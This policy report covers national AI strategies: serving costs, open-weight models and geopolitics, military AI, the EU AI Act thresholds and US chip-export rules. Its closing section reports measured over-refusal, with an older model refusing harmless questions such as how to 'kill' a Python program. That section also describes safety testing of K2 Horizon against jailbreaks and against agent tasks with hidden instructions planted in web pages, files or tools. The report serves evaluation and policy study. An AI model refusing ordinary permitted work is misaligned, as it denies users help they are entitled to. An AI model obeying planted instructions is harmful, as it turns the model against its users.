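The last figure comes from a benchmark that NVIDIA publishes for a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with questions and answers of about this length. K2 Horizon could be faster or slower. The number of chips is

(users × tokens per user × peak factor) / (seconds per day × tokens per second per chip)

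= (1,000,000 × 10,000 × 3) / (86,400 × 600) ≈ 580.

Including a fifth more to cover repairs and failures, the state needs about 700 chips, or 88 servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $12 million a year, or about $12 per user. They would draw roughly a megawatt.

Longer answers would require many more chips. IFM recommends running K2 Horizon at high reasoning effort and allowing at least 32,768 tokens for each answer. If the average answer grew to 10,000 tokens, each user would account for 55,000 tokens a day, and the same formula would give about 3,800 H200s, including the spare fifth. That is probably too low, because a chip takes longer to write a token than to read one. In Nvidia's test, each user received only about ten tokens a second, so a 10,000-token answer would take 17 minutes. Faster answers would require fewer users on each server and therefore still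 more chips. The model also has medium and low reasoning settings, according to vLLM, and a public service would probably use them for simple questions.

Newer chips reduce the number needed. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) reports gains of up to four times over the H200's generation, which would bring the first estimate down to about 175 chips. South Korea's budget for its public chatbot is enough for about 2,000 B200s and ten million daily users, which implies a similar 200 chips per million users. LMSYS also gives a best case of 13,000 output tokens a second per chip for the DeepSeek R1 model. About 20 chips would be enough at that speed, but specialists set that record and a government should not count on matching it.

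G42's licence would cover even the 3,800-chip version several times over. A poorer state could afford the smaller version, but it would have to buy the chips before it needed them.

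## Effects on strategic competition and military power

The United States and China can put pressure on other states by controlling something those states need and can't get elsewhere. Open-weight models make this harder to do with AI, because a state that loses one supplier's model can download another. The argument that the spread of AI models weakens both leaders has three premises:

1. The best open-weight models stay within months of the frontier.
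2. Models that old are good enough for most of what states want to do.
3. Nobody can take back weights after publication.

If all three are true, other states can refuse American or Chinese demands and still have useful AI.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, makes a detailed case for the first two. His paper comes from the Austrian institute oiip, which worked on it with the country's defence ministry. He describes two contests: the United States and China compete to lead, and whichever comes second loses a great deal, while all other states compete over the terms on which they depend on those two. In his view, these other states can use AI for targeting, logistics and public services without training a frontier model, as long as their institutions know how.

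### Whether open models will stay close to the frontier

According to Späth, a closed developer pulls ahead by spending heavily, and open developers catch up when its progress slows. He estimates that catching up takes three to six months, close to Epoch AI's average of four. However, ORF Middle East reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier.

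Much of the catching up depends on distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about attempts to copy their models this way. Späth doubts that they can reliably prevent it, but he also says that the recent pattern of catching up need not continue. If distillation stopped working, states that had planned around open models would be left relying on models that were falling behind.

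*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, predicts that suppliers will stop publishing their best models. A frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that money is hard to recover if the model is published. A government or developer may also decide that a model is too dangerous to publish. The leading companies also learn from how customers use their products and can buy exclusive rights to good training environments. Nvidia is a partial exception because it sells chips and benefits when models are cheap, but it can't compete too aggressively with the AI companies that buy from it.

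So far this prediction is partly right. Meta and Alibaba still publish large models but keep their best ones closed, so the suppliers decide how far open models lag behind the frontier.

The lag can also be longer than it looks, because measuring it from public release leaves out the time when only selected partners had the model. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview two months before the public got a comparable model. If open developers need another four months to match the public model, a state that relies on their models is six months behind Anthropic's partners.

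### When an older model is good enough

ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models can already handle most business work, and that once a model is good enough, buyers choose on price. DeepSeek V4 cost about one-seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, the Chinese share of weekly use rose from under 2 percent in October 2024 to over 45 percent in April 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly price-conscious developers, so these figures are weak evidence of what governments buy.

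*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that governments often have not worked out which of their plans need the best models, and calls this distinction critical. The memo, by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, came from a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment.

Some uses of AI depend on how good the model is, and others on how much better it is than an opponent's. A ministry that translates tax forms gets the same benefit whatever model its neighbour has, but one that defends a power grid is less secure if the neighbour can attack it with a better model. Relative quality also matters in markets where a small lead grows quickly and the winner takes most of the business, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. It matters at least partly in battlefield targeting, which Späth lists among the things that other states can do with open models.

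### Two rivals six months apart

A short lag in AI capability can matter a lot in cyber operations. Suppose two hostile states, A and B, use the same commercial software. State A has a frontier model that is good at finding security flaws, while State B has an open model with the abilities A's model had six months earlier.

Suppose also that A's model improves enough each month to find ten additional serious flaws, and that B's model finds the same flaws six months later. Neither state tells the software's maker. Each state repairs the flaws it knows about in its own systems, halving the number still unrepaired every two months.

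With ten new flaws a month, a state always has about

10 × 2 / ln 2 ≈ 29

flaws that it has found but not yet repaired. State A can attack B through those 29 and through the 60 that B cannot find yet, or 89 in total. State B can attack only through flaws that A has failed to repair in six months. Three halvings leave an eighth of the 29, or about 4.

| B's lag | Flaws A can use against B | Flaws B can use against A |
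|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 29 |
| 3 months | 59 | 10 |
| 6 months | 89 | 4 |
| 12 months | 149 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Repairing its own flaws faster helps B only a little. If B halved its unrepaired flaws every month instead of every two months, A could still use 74 flaws, because B can't repair the ones it can't find. Slow repairs by A help B much more. If A took four months to halve its unrepaired flaws, B could use about 20 of them instead of 4. Hospitals and power companies often repair their systems slowly, so this is a realistic weakness for a leading state.

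State B is therefore at a serious disadvantage, but four flaws may still be enough for it to cause great damage if one of them is in the software that runs a power grid. An open model may give a small state some ability to retaliate, which could deter an attack, but not an equal chance of winning.

Whether A keeps the flaws secret matters as much as the lag. If A reported them to the software's maker, B could install the same repairs as everyone else, and its safety would depend on how quickly it did so. Anthropic's partners had Mythos for that purpose, and the model found flaws in the OpenBSD operating system that experts had missed for 27 years. But a state whose rival keeps such flaws secret needs a frontier model of its own or an ally with one. That helps explain why India and Singapore worried about Mythos even though both have national AI programmes.

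Such a lead may also be brief. Within weeks of Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model in British government tests to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. But both models are closed, so GPT-5.5 did not help states that have only open models.

### What a state can do with weights nobody can recall

The claim that nobody can recall published weights is the safest of the three, and the UAE has put it to the test. Four months after the country agreed to cut its AI ties with China, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, which is built on the Chinese model Qwen. The United States still approved chips for G42. Either American officials did not count the use of downloaded weights as a tie with China, or they did not think it was worth a dispute.

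ORF Middle East expects American trade and security agencies to look more closely at companies that build on Chinese models, as they did with buyers of Huawei's telephone networks. The United States could deny chips to anyone using the models, even though it could not delete the weights.

Model weights also lose value at different rates. A model that translates letters well in 2026 will still do so in 2028, but if the thought experiment is roughly right, a model for finding security flaws will be nearly useless against a well-defended rival within about a year. A state that needs its models for defence has to keep getting new ones, so it depends on suppliers' future decisions as well as the weights it already has.

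Suppliers can sell other products along with a free model. The Tony Blair Institute calls this "vertical lock-in" and gives the example of Huawei, which markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A government that rents the whole package from Huawei depends on its supplier much as it would if it rented from Amazon, whereas downloading DeepSeek and running it on its own servers would let it leave whenever it liked.

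The spread of capable models weakens the US position more than China's. America's most valuable models are closed, so its officials can offer or refuse access to them. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese government during a trip to Japan that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. Such an offer is worth less for any task that a free model does nearly as well.

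China gives up less, because its companies publish most of the best open models. It gains users and some influence over technical standards. It cannot switch off a published model, but it could stop the supply of new ones. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. It could presumably also order Alibaba or Moonshot to stop publishing models.

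### What armed forces have deployed

Some of the most effective military AI does not use open-weight language models. Several of the best-known projects in smaller states have so far only been announced.

| State | System | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven Smart System | In use against Iran, 2026 | Claude, a closed model |
| Ukraine | Drones that steer themselves to a target | In combat | Image recognition on the drone |
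| Ukraine | Brave1 Dataroom | Open to over 100 companies | Combat footage for training |
| Israel | The Gospel and Lavender | In use in Gaza | Analysis of surveillance data |
| Israel | Arabic-language intelligence model | In training in late 2024, use unconfirmed | Intercepted conversations |
| France | Models for the armed forces | Under contract, extent of use unpublished | Mistral |
| Singapore | Planning and decision tools | Announced in 2025 | Mistral |
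| UAE | Omen aircraft, from EDGE and Anduril | Ordered in 2025, in development | American design |
| China | ChatBIT | Research paper, 2024 | Llama |

Späth reports that Maven, which combines Anthropic's Claude with software from the American company Palantir, helped planners choose over 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours in February 2026. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. Späth also reports an earlier test in which a team of 20 people using Maven matched the speed of the 2,000-person team that chose targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

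These figures measure speed, not whether the targets were correct. If 20 people had to approve 1,000 targets in a day, each person would have about 29 minutes per target, working around the clock. The same caution applies to figures for Israel's Gospel, which identifies buildings to bomb. According to Späth, it allowed the army to produce about 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously produced 50 a year. Lavender flagged tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. People have little time to catch mistakes when a system produces targets this quickly.

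A smaller state could probably afford the computing power for a system like Maven. Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, twice the amount in the earlier example of a national model with a million daily users. Under the same assumptions, handling that many would take about 1,400 H200 chips, far fewer than G42 may buy. The state would also need satellites, aircraft, secure communications and trained staff, which cost much more. Whether an open model would do the work as well as Claude is unknown.

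Ukraine has gone further than any other new entrant in using AI in combat. Its most advanced drones carry a camera and a small computer, so they can lock on to a moving target and finish the attack even after Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones. Ukraine says a person confirms every strike, but Späth points out that nobody can call off a drone once jamming has cut its link.

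The spread of language models has contributed little to AI-guided drones, which rely on image recognition. Ukraine's government describes its national language model, based on Google's Gemma, mainly as a tool for public services. The footage of real combat used to train drones' image recognition is scarce. Through the Brave1 Dataroom, Ukraine's defence ministry gives companies from allied countries access to more than 2 million hours of drone video. Few other states have comparable footage to share.

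Israel's military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, has tried to build a language model from data that nobody else has. The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported in March 2025 that the unit had trained the model on intercepted conversations in spoken Arabic, because existing models mostly covered the formal written language. The aim was a chatbot that could answer questions about people under surveillance. The developers wanted about 100 billion words of training data. By comparison, the Saudi team behind ALLaM had 270 billion tokens of natural Arabic of all kinds.

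The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and its use is unconfirmed. If it works, it is a good example of a national model that outperforms frontier models at one task. But language models generate false claims, and a false claim about a person under surveillance could lead to an arrest or an air strike.

France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in December 2025 that gives all the ministry's services access to the company's models, run on computers under French control. Singapore's defence technology agency and its defence laboratory announced in 2025 that they would adapt Mistral's models for military planning and decision-making. Neither government has published results showing how useful the models are.

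Under both arrangements, the government runs a model supplied under contract by a company in a friendly country. This differs from downloading an open model because the company doesn't have to publish its best work, and from renting a closed one because the government runs the model itself. For Singapore, this reduces dependence on the United States and China but adds some dependence on France. Mistral's models also trail the leading ones, so they would leave either government in B's position in the thought experiment.

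EDGE, the UAE's state-owned defence group, makes drones and guided weapons. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with the American company Anduril, and the UAE agreed to buy the first 50 of Omen, an autonomous aircraft then still in development. Because Anduril is American, US export law applies to it, as it does to Nvidia's chips. No public evidence links Falcon or K2, the UAE's language models, to a deployed weapon, so their success is little evidence of the country's military strength.

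The best-known military use of an open-weight model is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described in a June 2024 paper. They had fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help with intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce it in China. After Reuters reported on the paper in November 2024, Meta said that one outdated model made no difference, and within days it allowed American defence agencies to use Llama.

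ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built on Llama, shows that a licence cannot stop a foreign army from using an open model. How much the army gained is unclear, because the researchers described an experiment rather than a deployed system. Chinese developers have since built better models than Llama, so China's armed forces no longer need it.

### What researchers advise these states to do

Researchers broadly agree that no middle power can control every layer of AI, and most think governments should spend more on using AI than on trying to match the most advanced models. They disagree about whether a state should train its own models and how far it can trust the United States.

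| Source | Main advice | Train a national model? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham House | Choose between specialising, aligning, sharing and hedging | Depends on the choice | Different for each |
| Tony Blair Institute | Build skills and tools around open models | Usually not | Suppliers stop publishing |
| *Against Comparative Advantage* | Keep a state-backed laboratory as a fallback | Yes, near the open frontier | The model ages quickly |
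| Späth (oiip) | Choose dependencies and learn to use AI well | Not at the frontier | Open models fall behind |
| Brookings | Pool money and purchasing with other middle powers | Jointly, for selected uses | Partners do not agree |
| Stanford | Bargain for assured access and keep a backup | As a backup | Washington breaks its word |
| CNAS (advice to Washington) | Make American access predictable | Help partners to do so | Allies do not believe it |

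Chatham House gives the most detail on the requirements and risks of each choice. A state that specialises must have and keep something the leading powers can't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chip-making machines. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for a little over $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. A state that aligns with one leading power gets technology quickly but has few options if that power changes its policy. Sharing requires trust between governments, and hedging requires engineers who can make American, Chinese and domestic systems work together. Chatham House considers Japan and Singapore suited to hedging because they can afford it.

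*Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national models by comparing them to South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in making steel. The Korean company POSCO built a steelworks anyway, and by 1985 its costs were lower than those of the Japanese leader, Nippon Steel. The comparison is imperfect because a steelworks can sell much the same product for decades, while a model is out of date within a year or two. But the essay argues only that governments should have a model that always works and skilled people who can improve it, not that they should match the frontier. Having both also strengthens their position in negotiations with American companies.

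The Tony Blair Institute would have states adapt open models, collect national data and change what governments buy, instead of building a national model of the kind that *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes. This is cheaper and probably right for most public services. But either approach would leave a state months behind the frontier, so both would be poor plans for a state facing a hostile neighbour with frontier cyber tools.

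Brookings proposes focusing less on chatbots and more on AI for hospitals, power grids, ports and factories, where buyers may care more about who controls the system than about its price. It proposes starting with joint projects around Japan's Noetra and using government purchasing to create a market. Public bodies in the European Union spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods and services. Half a percent of that would match the 10 billion euros of public money on offer for the EU's large AI data centres. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could supply tens of billions. It contrasts Airbus, which had capital and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had neither and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

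The Stanford memo and CNAS both consider a deal with Washington. In the memo's version, the United States would promise access to its best models in return for commitments on safety and security. The memo gives good reasons to doubt such a deal. Many governments don't see the United States as a reliable partner, and those without minerals, cheap energy or a large market have little to offer. A state may also be able to use its leverage only once, because the other side then finds a different supplier. CNAS tells Washington not to expect any ally to depend wholly on American technology, and to become a "partner of choice" by making access more predictable. After the June suspension of Fable 5, a promise would need to carry some consequence for Washington if it broke it, and neither CNAS nor the memo explains what that could be.

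These strategies protect against different dangers, so a state can combine them. The UAE has aligned with Washington for chips and frontier models, and it trains K2 as a fallback. A poorer state can build a cheaper fallback by adapting an open model and hosting it on its own servers. For cyber defence, neither state has a good substitute for an ally with frontier models.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

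The United States and China have each created a group for these states to join. Pax Silica, the American initiative, covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to models. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai whose stated aim is to promote cooperation and shared rules for AI.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other Pax Silica participants, including the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats protecting AI supply chains as a joint task. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the American announcement, lists five proposed working groups on policy, adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs and security. Most of these states want guaranteed access to chips or models, but none of the groups' titles mentions it.

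Israel has signed a US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies, and the head of its AI directorate called the approach "Collaborative Sovereignty". Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports that a central aim is to stop sensitive technical knowledge from leaking. That aim could eventually conflict with the UAE's practice of publishing its models' weights, data and code.

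The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Few of the founders have trained a large model, so WAICO offers them a say they would not otherwise have in the rules for AI.

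The practical benefits of joining WAICO are modest so far. Chinese President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, China Economic Review, 2026). If all of them went to the 28 founders other than China, each would get about 36 places a year. China's free models are worth more to these states, but a state can download them without joining.

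Kazakhstan joined both groups within a few weeks. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June (Kemelova, *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*, 2026), the first Central Asian country to do so (The Times of Central Asia, *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO*, 2026), and became a founding member of WAICO in July. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by RUSI, a London defence institute, says that no other Pax Silica signatory belongs to WAICO. But The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) lists Qatar among WAICO's founders, and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration. If both lists are accurate, Kazakhstan and Qatar both belong to the two groups.

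Kazakhstan has practical reasons for joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. RUSI reports that both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and that the first was late because it had to wait for an American export licence. A much larger site in the coal and power town of Ekibastuz is due to have 100,000 Nvidia chips at a planned cost of $10 billion. Two of the country's main language models are built on Llama. Kazakhstan got AlemLLM from China and hopes for more joint research and technology transfer. It has also offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. Hosting them would give it more influence in WAICO than it is likely to have in Pax Silica.

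Washington may soon make countries choose between Pax Silica and overlapping initiatives. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that says countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The letter is undated, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. Radio Azattyk's *Pax Silica или WAICO* reported that Kazakhstan was being asked to choose between the two. The draft doesn't name China, and Brookings worries that the rule could also apply to projects unrelated to China, such as one between Japan and Europe.

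If Washington forced a choice, Kazakhstan would probably leave WAICO, because it can keep using Chinese open-weight models without being a member but can't fill the Ekibastuz site without American licences. But many other governments started national AI projects because they feared that Washington would use its technology to give them orders, and such a demand would confirm that fear.

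## Rules designed for a few developers

Most rules for advanced AI date from 2023 and 2024, when a handful of companies made all the strongest models. Legislators wanted to regulate those companies without burdening everyone else, and most chose training compute as the test. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

### Where the UAE's models fall

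The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. It must then test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

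Other thresholds are higher. California's Senate Bill 53 begins at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ for its safety duties. A.X K2, which came out of the Korean government's own contest, used about one-sixtieth of that. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

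None of the UAE's models is likely to have passed even the European threshold. For the K2 Horizon flagship, *K2-Horizon* gives 15.1 trillion tokens of pre-training, 1.9 trillion of mid-training and 0.33 trillion of fine-tuning, so

6 × 23.6 billion × 17.3 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (6ND) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | 9 × 10²³ | 9% |
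| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% |
| K2 Horizon 375B (UAE) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Falcon-180B (UAE) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| K2 Horizon 32B (UAE) | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 46% |
| K2-V2 (UAE), pre-training only | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 51% |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| GPT-4 (United States) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 210% |

The compute figure for K2-V2 leaves out its later training. That training would have had to cover another 11.5 trillion tokens, nearly as many as pre-training, to bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP. K2 Horizon's mid-training used a sixth of that 11.5 trillion figure.

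The flagship's estimate omits three things that the Act would count:

- The 6ND formula ignores attention. Based on the model's published dimensions, this would add at most 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days. At 300 trillion operations a second per chip, it would have taken more than 50,000 H200s to reach the threshold in that time.
- The Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate synthetic training text. Writing 10 trillion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The generating model would need around 375 billion active parameters to push the total past 10²⁵. For comparison, *K2-V2* names Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as the models that wrote many of its worked solutions in mathematics.

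Cumulative compute is also hard to count when a developer reuses part of an older model. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean model's developer copied about 2.3 percent of the parameters from the earlier Solar Open 1. A strict count might include some of the older model's training, but there is no obvious way to decide how much.

### What Europe asks of an open model from Abu Dhabi

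The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Offering downloadable weights counts as putting a model on the market, so the Act covers K2 Horizon. The Commission's guidelines treat most text-generating models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose, including nearly all the models that new entrants have trained from scratch.

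The Act sets fewer requirements for open models. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there either. It still needs a policy for respecting copyright and must publish a summary of its training data. MBZUAI should find the summary easy to write, since it has released its pre-training data. These exemptions don't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

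K2 Horizon's Apache 2.0 licence clearly qualifies. Falcon-180B's probably doesn't, because companies need TII's permission to offer the model as a shared hosted service. The Act therefore favours MBZUAI's kind of release over TII's. Falcon-180B came out before the Act, though, and TII has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

Adapted models may have no responsible developer under these rules. According to the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The first K2 Think used perhaps 0.2 percent of the compute Alibaba had used to train Qwen. The threshold can also produce arbitrary results. The Saudi ALLaM models were built on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The 13B version added 1.2 trillion tokens, or 60 percent, and would exceed the threshold.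 The 70B version added 600 billion, or 30 percent, and would fall just short, even though it is larger and took more compute to adapt.

Enforcement would also be harder against Abu Dhabi than against a company with European customers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a state-funded university may have little turnover or property in Europe. But MBZUAI has an office in Paris and distributes K2 Horizon through Amazon and Nebius, both of which do business in the EU. The Commission could order the model off the European market, and the hosting companies would presumably comply, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

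The EU also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers follow the Act. The first list of signatories, a few weeks later, included OpenAI, Google and Mistral but no company from the UAE or China.

### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

GPT-4 is over the European threshold and DeepSeek-V3.2 is under it, although DeepSeek's model scores 20 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

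The Act came into force in August 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model released in September 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 using about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it falls threefold a year, the newer model would need 10²⁴ FLOP. The K2 Horizon flagship used more compute than either figure, so it is probably more capable than the models the threshold was meant to identify.

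The Commission can change the threshold, and the Act mentions better algorithms as a reason to do so. But lowering it to 2 × 10²³ would also cover Falcon-40B, a weak model from 2023 that used 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, because an old, inefficient model can use as much training compute as a new, efficient one. A lower threshold would also bring in university projects, which legislators meant to spare. Raising it would keep the rules focused on the richest companies, while a growing number of capable models fell outside them.

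Training compute also misses gains made when a model is used, such as K2 Think's from choosing the best of three answers.

The Act lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on its test results, its number of users and similar evidence. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to candidates. It would be odd to start with K2 Horizon, because several Chinese open-weight models are stronger. Judging models one by one is more accurate than using a threshold, but the regulator needs its own experts and has to find each model first. It may not find an open-weight model until thousands of people have downloaded it.

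### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration took a different approach in its last week in office and tried to control where large numbers of chips could go. The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan and South Korea, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely barred.
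- Everyone else had a national cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s for 2025 to 2027. This group included the UAE, India, Switzerland and Singapore.

The cap had several exceptions. A government that made a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. A company from a capped country could apply for approved status, which would let it buy up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap.

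The exception for small orders would have been enough for most new entrants. At 300 trillion operations a second each, 1,700 H100s could do all of the K2 Horizon flagship's training, apart from reinforcement learning, in about eight weeks. The rule would have limited how many people a capped country could serve and made frontier training harder, but it would not have stopped the kind of training the UAE, Switzerland and India have done so far.

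The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have required a licence for most destinations. The control could extend to models trained abroad on American chips, so exporting a closed Emirati model of that size might have required a US licence. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one. Each strong open release would therefore have loosened the control on closed models. A foreign developer could also have avoided the licensing requirement by publishing its weights, which would have spread the model further than any export.

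### What replaced it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The cap on Switzerland, India and Singapore therefore never took effect. The UAE and Kazakhstan gained less from the decision, because American rules from 2023 already required licences to export advanced chips to both.

The same day, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. Washington has since negotiated with buyers individually. It reached an agreement with the UAE two days after the warning. In July 2025 the White House issued an order to promote American AI exports, and Stanford HAI lists the launch of Pax Silica in December as a further step towards a group of trusted suppliers and buyers.

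The UAE has done better under this system. G42's November licence covers 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which is more than the rule's basic cap for the whole country over three years. A poorer state with nothing to invest in America has less to bargain with, but under the rule it would at least have known how many chips it could buy.

The new arrangements contain no general control on weights. The published conditions of G42's licence cover security and reporting, not what the company may train or publish. If the legal account of the June 2026 order suspending Fable 5 is right, the order suggests that Washington may still use the old rule's category for weights. The Commerce Department had said that it would not enforce the rule, but that statement did not remove it from the regulations.

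### Who made safety commitments

TII and G42 were among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. South Korea's Naver and Samsung and China's Zhipu AI also signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model that it could not keep below that level, but nobody enforces these promises.

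G42 published its framework in February 2025. It lists two dangerous abilities to monitor, helping people create biological threats and carrying out cyberattacks, and sets stricter safeguards as those abilities increase. TII seems not to have published one. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including G42 and Naver but not TII.

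MBZUAI, which now makes the UAE's largest models, did not sign the Seoul commitments. G42 co-released both versions of K2 Think, so G42's framework might apply to them. K2 Horizon came from MBZUAI's own institute, and it is unclear whether any published framework covers it.

Frameworks of this kind also suit closed models better, because they rely mainly on safeguards the developer controls, such as filtering requests, banning abusive users and protecting the weights from theft. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these. It can still test the model before release and decide not to publish, so testing matters more for an open developer than for a closed one.

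### How MBZUAI tested K2 Horizon

MBZUAI's launch statement on 3 September 2026 did not mention safety testing. IFM offered the compressed flagship a day later on a page that listed 18 capability measures and no safety results. The safety results came with the technical report in November, about two months after the weights became public. MBZUAI may have run some of the tests before the launch, but outsiders could not judge the model's safety when it came out.

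The tests themselves are extensive. *K2-Horizon* describes 88 sets of questions for the chat version, with 16,458 answers from each model, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded. The researchers put the older K2-V2 through all but one of the same sets. A score of 1 is best:

| Area | K2 Horizon | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | 0.918 | 0.967 |
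| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous | 0.800 | 0.637 |

Although their totals are equal, K2 Horizon is more useful than K2-V2 and somewhat easier to misuse. K2-V2 refused more attacks, but it also refused many harmless questions. In its own earlier tests, it scored only 0.11 on one set of such questions, which included how to "kill" a Python program.

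K2 Horizon did well at refusing openly harmful requests, scoring 0.976. Its weakest result on direct harm was 0.760, for refusing to help with cyberattacks. The first K2 Think scored only 0.47 on a similar test, although the two tests used different methods. The scores are probably optimistic, since the researchers asked each question once and did not let an attacker adjust to the answers, as a real attacker would.

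MBZUAI also wrote tests about the UAE. K2 Horizon refused 99.5 percent of harmful requests about Emirati institutions, royal-family members and infrastructure, compared with 96 percent for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a separate test of leading questions about the UAE, K2 Horizon declined to answer 12 percent and gave fully neutral answers to 71 percent. A foreign developer would be unlikely to write tests like these, and a local one knows which requests are dangerous there. But MBZUAI is a state university, so outsiders should check how it distinguishes harmful questions about the government from unwelcome ones.

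The team tested the model as an agent on 311 tasks in isolated computer environments. In 40, the user's request was harmless but a web page, file or tool contained hidden instructions to do something harmful. Another 57 were entirely harmless and tested whether the model would still do ordinary work.

Most of these tests measure whether the model refuses, which matters less for an open model because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A more useful test would measure how much the model can help a determined attacker after the refusals are removed. Some of the agent tasks give some evidence of this, because they require the model to carry out an attack. But neither set of tests measures how much the model would help someone build a biological weapon, one of the two dangers in G42's framework.

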